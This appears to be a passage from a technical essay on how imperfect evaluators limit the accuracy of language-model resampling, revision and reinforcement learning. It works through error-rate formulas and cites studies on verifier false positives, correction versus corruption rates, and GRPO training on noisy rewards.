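In the running example, the evaluator's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by (1 − β)/α = 8.5, which raises the probability from the base rate of 40% to 85%. A developer can therefore reach 85% accuracy by having the model try again until the evaluator accepts an answer. Since the evaluator accepts 40% of answers, this takes 2.5 attempts on average.

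With a limit of N attempts, some questions end without an accepted answer. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, counts these as failures and derives the exact chance of success:

[p(1 − β)/q] × [1 − (1 − q)^N].

The first factor is the chance that an accepted answer is right, and the second is the chance that the evaluator accepts at least one of the N answers.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of submitting a right answer |
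|---|---|
| 1, without the evaluator | 40% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 10 | 84% |
| Unlimited | 85% |

Filtering a single attempt reduces the number of problems solved, because the evaluator discards some right answers and nothing replaces them. Iyengar found this with a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Submitting every first attempt resolved 32.5% of the issues, while submitting only those that a model-based verifier rated above 0.5 resolved 25.1%. Iyengar's proposed method for deciding whether and how strictly to filter used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

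Further attempts cannot raise accuracy above 85%, because on every attempt an average of 6 in 40 accepted answers are wrong. False positives cause this cap. If α were zero, accuracy would approach 100% with more attempts for any β below 1, and false negatives would only increase the number of attempts needed. When α is above zero, false negatives also lower the cap, but usually by less. In the example, halving α raises the cap to 92%, while halving β raises it only to 86%.

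Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how accurate models can get by writing programs until one passes a short set of tests. They used a much longer set to check which passing programs were right. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. Some of these models could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because GPT-4o's first attempts were right more often than their passing programs.

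They also tested cases where a wrong program that passes does up to eight times as much harm as a right one does good. The best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computation was free. Tasks that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a pass on a hard task is more likely to be false. When the model was weak and the harm was large enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

Iyengar reports what looks like the opposite pattern. On one set of programming tasks, the short tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early small model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. The two results are compatible because Iyengar's percentage is α, the share of wrong programs that pass, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose the tests never reject a correct program, and the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%.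 About 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs, even though the tests catch a smaller share of them.

If the evaluator gives a score, the developer can raise the cap by requiring a higher score to pass. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that the accuracy of resampling until an answer passes depends, for a given question, only on the base rate and the evaluator's pairs of error rates at different thresholds. With unlimited attempts, accuracy depends on the ratio (1 − β)/α at the strictest thresholds, where the evaluator rejects almost everything. Gains from the first few attempts depend on how it behaves when it accepts almost everything. A developer therefore can't predict the result of many attempts from the result of a few. On one mathematics problem,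 two evaluators performed alike at first and then diverged. Picking the highest-scoring of N answers leads to the same limit, but it is less accurate than resampling for the same amount of computation.

### Best of three on school mathematics

Yang and colleagues had a model write three answers to each problem in GSM8K and used their model-based verifier to pick one. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 87.0% with Qwen3-30B, but fell from 84.2% to 83.8% with the newer Qwen3.6-35B. When they repeated the procedure on programming tasks but picked answers by running tests, the newer model's accuracy rose from 78.4% to 83.2%. They conclude that the verifier was too unreliable to rank the stronger model's answers.

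A fall of 0.4 points is about five of the 1,319 problems, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so it is safer to conclude that the verifier gave no measurable benefit. The full system, which also has the model revise its answers, reached 91.0% with the same base model, so there were still errors to remove.

Even the gain with the older model is smaller than the odds rule suggests. The verifier's precision and recall implied error rates of about α = 0.28 and β = 0.13. If all problems were equally hard and the three attempts were independent, picking an accepted answer whenever there was one would give an accuracy of about 93%, but the observed accuracy was 87.0%.

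The most likely reason for the shortfall is that a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems. In Iyengar's example from MATH, a harder set of problems, Llama-3-8B answered correctly on 27% of attempts. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. They did so only 61% of the time, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. On such problems, the evaluator usually has no right answer to pick, and each new attempt gives it another chance to accept a wrong one.

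Asking for more verdicts on each answer helps only under a specific condition. Iyengar proves that a majority vote raises the cap for a question if it increases the acceptance of right answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of wrong ones. Using eight language models as judges, Iyengar compared one vote with nine:

- On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, acceptance rose from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. That is a larger factor for the wrong answers, and the extra votes changed final accuracy by at most 0.3 points.
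- On GPQA, acceptance of wrong answers fell by a quarter while acceptance of right ones rose by 7%. Accuracy improved by 1.2 points with 4 candidate answers and 4.8 points with 64.

A third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 had convinced at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote mostly confirmed them.

### Revising rejected answers

Revision can produce a right answer when none of the candidates was right, but it can also spoil an answer that was right to begin with. Let f be the chance that revision fixes a rejected wrong answer, and b the chance that it breaks a rejected right one. If the model leaves accepted answers alone, accuracy after revision is

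p − pβb + (1 − p)(1 − α)f.

In this example, revision fixes 30% of the wrong answers the evaluator rejects (f = 0.3) and breaks 50% of the right ones it rejects (b = 0.5), and the evaluator has the usual error rates. At a base rate of 0.40, the evaluator rejects 54 wrong answers and 6 right ones out of 100. Revision fixes about 16 and breaks 3, so accuracy rises from 40% to 53%. At a base rate of 0.95, the evaluator rejects 45 wrong answers and about 142 right ones out of 1,000. Revision fixes about 13 and breaks 71, so accuracy falls from 95% to 89%.

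Revision raises accuracy when the fixes outnumber the breakages, (1 − p)(1 − α)f > pβb, or

p/(1 − p) < (1 − α)f / (βb).

Here the right-hand side is 3.6, so revision helps at base rates below 78%. Equivalently, revising a rejected answer helps only if its odds of being right are below f/b = 0.6, meaning a chance below 37.5%. A rejection lowers that chance to 10% when the base rate is 40%, but only to 76% when it is 95%.

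In the first case, the verdict helps a lot. If the model revised every answer, with the same f and b, accuracy would fall from 40% to 38%. If it revises only the rejected answers, accuracy rises to 53%. The 15-point difference arises because the verdict keeps the model from revising most of its correct answers.

Neither f nor b is a fixed property of a model. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for a system that checks claims against reference values. The paper points out that if the system flags an error without supplying the reference value, f is only the model's chance of getting the answer right on another try. That chance is near zero for an obscure fact the model never learned. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models' errors are harder to correct, in which case f may also fall as p rises. Even good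 feedback may leave f low if the model fails to use it.

Evaluators that run code also sometimes reject correct answers. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes a correct programming solution that failed tests generated from an unreliable reference program. One existing method that relies on generated tests stayed below its starting accuracy through every round of revision.

### Measuring fixes and breakages

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, proposes recording whether each answer was right before and after a further model call. The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the corruption rate is the share of right answers that become wrong. In critique followed by revision, these are (1 − α)f and βb. Accuracy rises if

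correction rate > [p/(1 − p)] × corruption rate.

The multiplier p/(1 − p) is 3 at a base rate of 0.75 and 19 at 0.95. At 0.95, no correction rate can make up for a corruption rate above 1/19, or 5.3%. The example's corruption rate is 0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5%, so accuracy at that base rate would fall even if revision fixed every wrong answer. Liu and Meng independently derived the same condition for repeated revision in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*.

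In Reitich's main experiment, one model answered 500 arithmetic problems alone and then again after seeing another model's worked solution to each. The experiment involved no critique, but its results can be counted the same way.

| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers corrupted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, shown Mistral's solutions | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 83.8% → 67.4% |
| Mistral, shown Llama 3.2's solutions | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 34.6% → 85.2% |

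Llama corrected 40% of its wrong answers, but it also changed correct answers to wrong ones. At its starting accuracy, it would have had to correct more than 140% of its wrong answers to make up for those changes, so even correcting all of them would not have been enough.

A second experiment measured only corruption. Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests and broke 28 (7.8%). When the prompt also included material written by Mistral, it broke 100 (28.0%). If 75% of programs were correct before revision, Llama would have to fix 24% of the incorrect ones to break even at the first corruption rate, and 84% at the second. Extra text in a prompt can therefore be harmful even when the instruction to revise stays the same.

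Most published studies report only the accuracy before and after revision, which leaves uncertain how often models correct wrong answers and how often they corrupt right ones. In Huang and colleagues' early negative result, for example, GPT-4 had 191 of 200 problems right before self-correction and 183 after. Reitich shows that it could have corrected anywhere from none to all nine of its wrong answers, and so must have corrupted between 8 and 17 right ones.

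Correction and corruption rates measured on one mixture of problems can also predict accuracy poorly on another. Reitich used overall rates to predict accuracy on new arithmetic problems. The average error was 0.8 percentage points when the mixture of difficulty levels stayed the same, but 7.1 points when all the problems came from one level. Using separate rates for each level reduced the 7.1-point error to 3.8 points.

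### Repeated revision

If the correction and corruption rates stay constant, accuracy after each round depends only on accuracy after the previous one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, show that it then approaches

correction rate / (correction rate + corruption rate),

whatever the starting accuracy. In the example this is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.075) ≈ 78%. It equals the break-even base rate, because accuracy stops changing at the point where fixes and breakages balance. Each round leaves 65.5% of the remaining distance to that limit:

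| Round | Starting from 40% | Starting from 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 89% |
| 2 | 62% | 85% |
| 3 | 68% | 83% |
| 5 | 74% | 80% |
| Limit | 78% | 78% |

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and eight sets of questions. They measured both rates in a single round of self-correction and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predicted curves closely matched the measured ones. Accuracy converged on the same final value even when the researchers changed its starting value. Their prompt asked the question again, so the experiments measure the combined effect of judging and revising. The results therefore cannot be used to recover α and β.

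Predictions that assume constant rates can be far off after many rounds of revision. Suppose half of the wrong answers each have a 60% chance of being fixed in each round, the other half can't be fixed, and the model never breaks a right answer. The first round corrects 30% of the wrong answers. If that rate held, only 17% would still be wrong after five rounds, but just over 50% actually would be, because the answers that can't be fixed make up a growing share of those that remain. Reitich found prediction errors with a similar cause in a chain of two different model calls. Predictions from overall rates missed the final accuracy by 12 percentage points on pairs of linear equations and by 11 on the most complex arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type of problem reduced the errors to 2 and 6 points.

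### Training on the verdicts

Reinforcement learning can use verdicts as rewards to change the model itself. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse a common method called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if the evaluator accepts it and 0 if not. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

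On average, a right answer earns 1 − β and a wrong one earns α, so the difference is J. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives J/√[q(1 − q)], where q is the share of answers accepted. In terms of the base rate for that question, Rad and colleagues obtain

dp/dt = η · J · p²(1 − p)² / √[q(1 − q)],

where t is training time and η is the learning rate. Every other factor is positive when p is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, accuracy rises towards 100%. If J is zero, it has no tendency to rise or fall, and if J is negative, it falls towards zero. Training cannot begin on a question that the model never answers correctly, because there is no right answer to reward.

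Mutual information cannot predict whether training on an evaluator's verdicts will make a model better or worse, because reversing the verdicts changes the sign of J but not the number of bits. A training program that treats verdicts as correct would improve the model if the evaluator's J were 0.20 and make it worse if J were −0.20.

A weak evaluator can train a model surprisingly well. At a base rate of 0.40, an evaluator that misjudges 40% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones provides only 3% of the information about correctness, yet the equation gives a rate of improvement about 20% as high as with a perfect evaluator. This is because, for small J, the information is roughly proportional to J², while the average update to the model is proportional to J. Random errors in individual verdicts largely cancel over many answers. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the expected difference in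 acceptance rates is about twice its standard error, and with 1,000 of each it is about nine times.

Repeated training also compounds small gains. With this evaluator, an acceptance multiplies the odds of being right by 1.5, so resampling until acceptance can raise accuracy only from 40% to 50%. Dorner and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning approaches the result of this resampling as the penalty for moving away from the original model shrinks to zero. If a developer trained a model to reproduce its accepted answers exactly, then repeated the process with the new model's answers, each round would multiply the odds by 1.5. Accuracy would rise from 40% to 50%, 60%, 69% and then 77%, as long as the evaluator's error rates stayed the same.

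Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs with artificially corrupted rewards. Accuracy on held-out tasks rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Their theory also predicts that every positive J leads to the same final accuracy and that its size affects only how quickly the model gets there, a result they call "rate, not fate". They trained the model for only two passes through the data, so the experiment is better evidence about whether accuracy rises or falls than about where it ends up.

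The equation describes average behaviour with small training steps. With a finite group of answers, chance can move accuracy either way, and this matters most when J is near zero. J must also be positive among answers to the same question. An evaluator that only separates easy questions from hard ones would give every answer in a group the same reward, so GRPO would have no training signal.

The more doubtful assumption is that the evaluator is equally likely to accept any wrong answer to a question. Suppose a model gives 100 answers to one question, 40 of them right. The evaluator accepts 85% of the right answers, always accepts 6 particular wrong ones and always rejects the other 54, so J starts at 0.75. After one round of training the model to reproduce the accepted answers, 85% of its answers are right. But the only wrong answers left are ones the evaluator always accepts, so α is now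 1 and J is −0.15. Accuracy falls to 83% after the second round and 80% after the third, and would eventually approach zero.

Rad and colleagues acknowledge that error rates can change during training, and their equation then gives only the direction at each moment. Their artificial noise did not test errors that persist on particular answers, the kind to expect when a model judges its own work. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) models this problem by separating the errors a verifier can detect from those it cannot. Self-training removes the detectable errors but reinforces the undetectable ones. These may do little damage in a short training run, however. Leaky tests, for example, had only a small effect on programming models.
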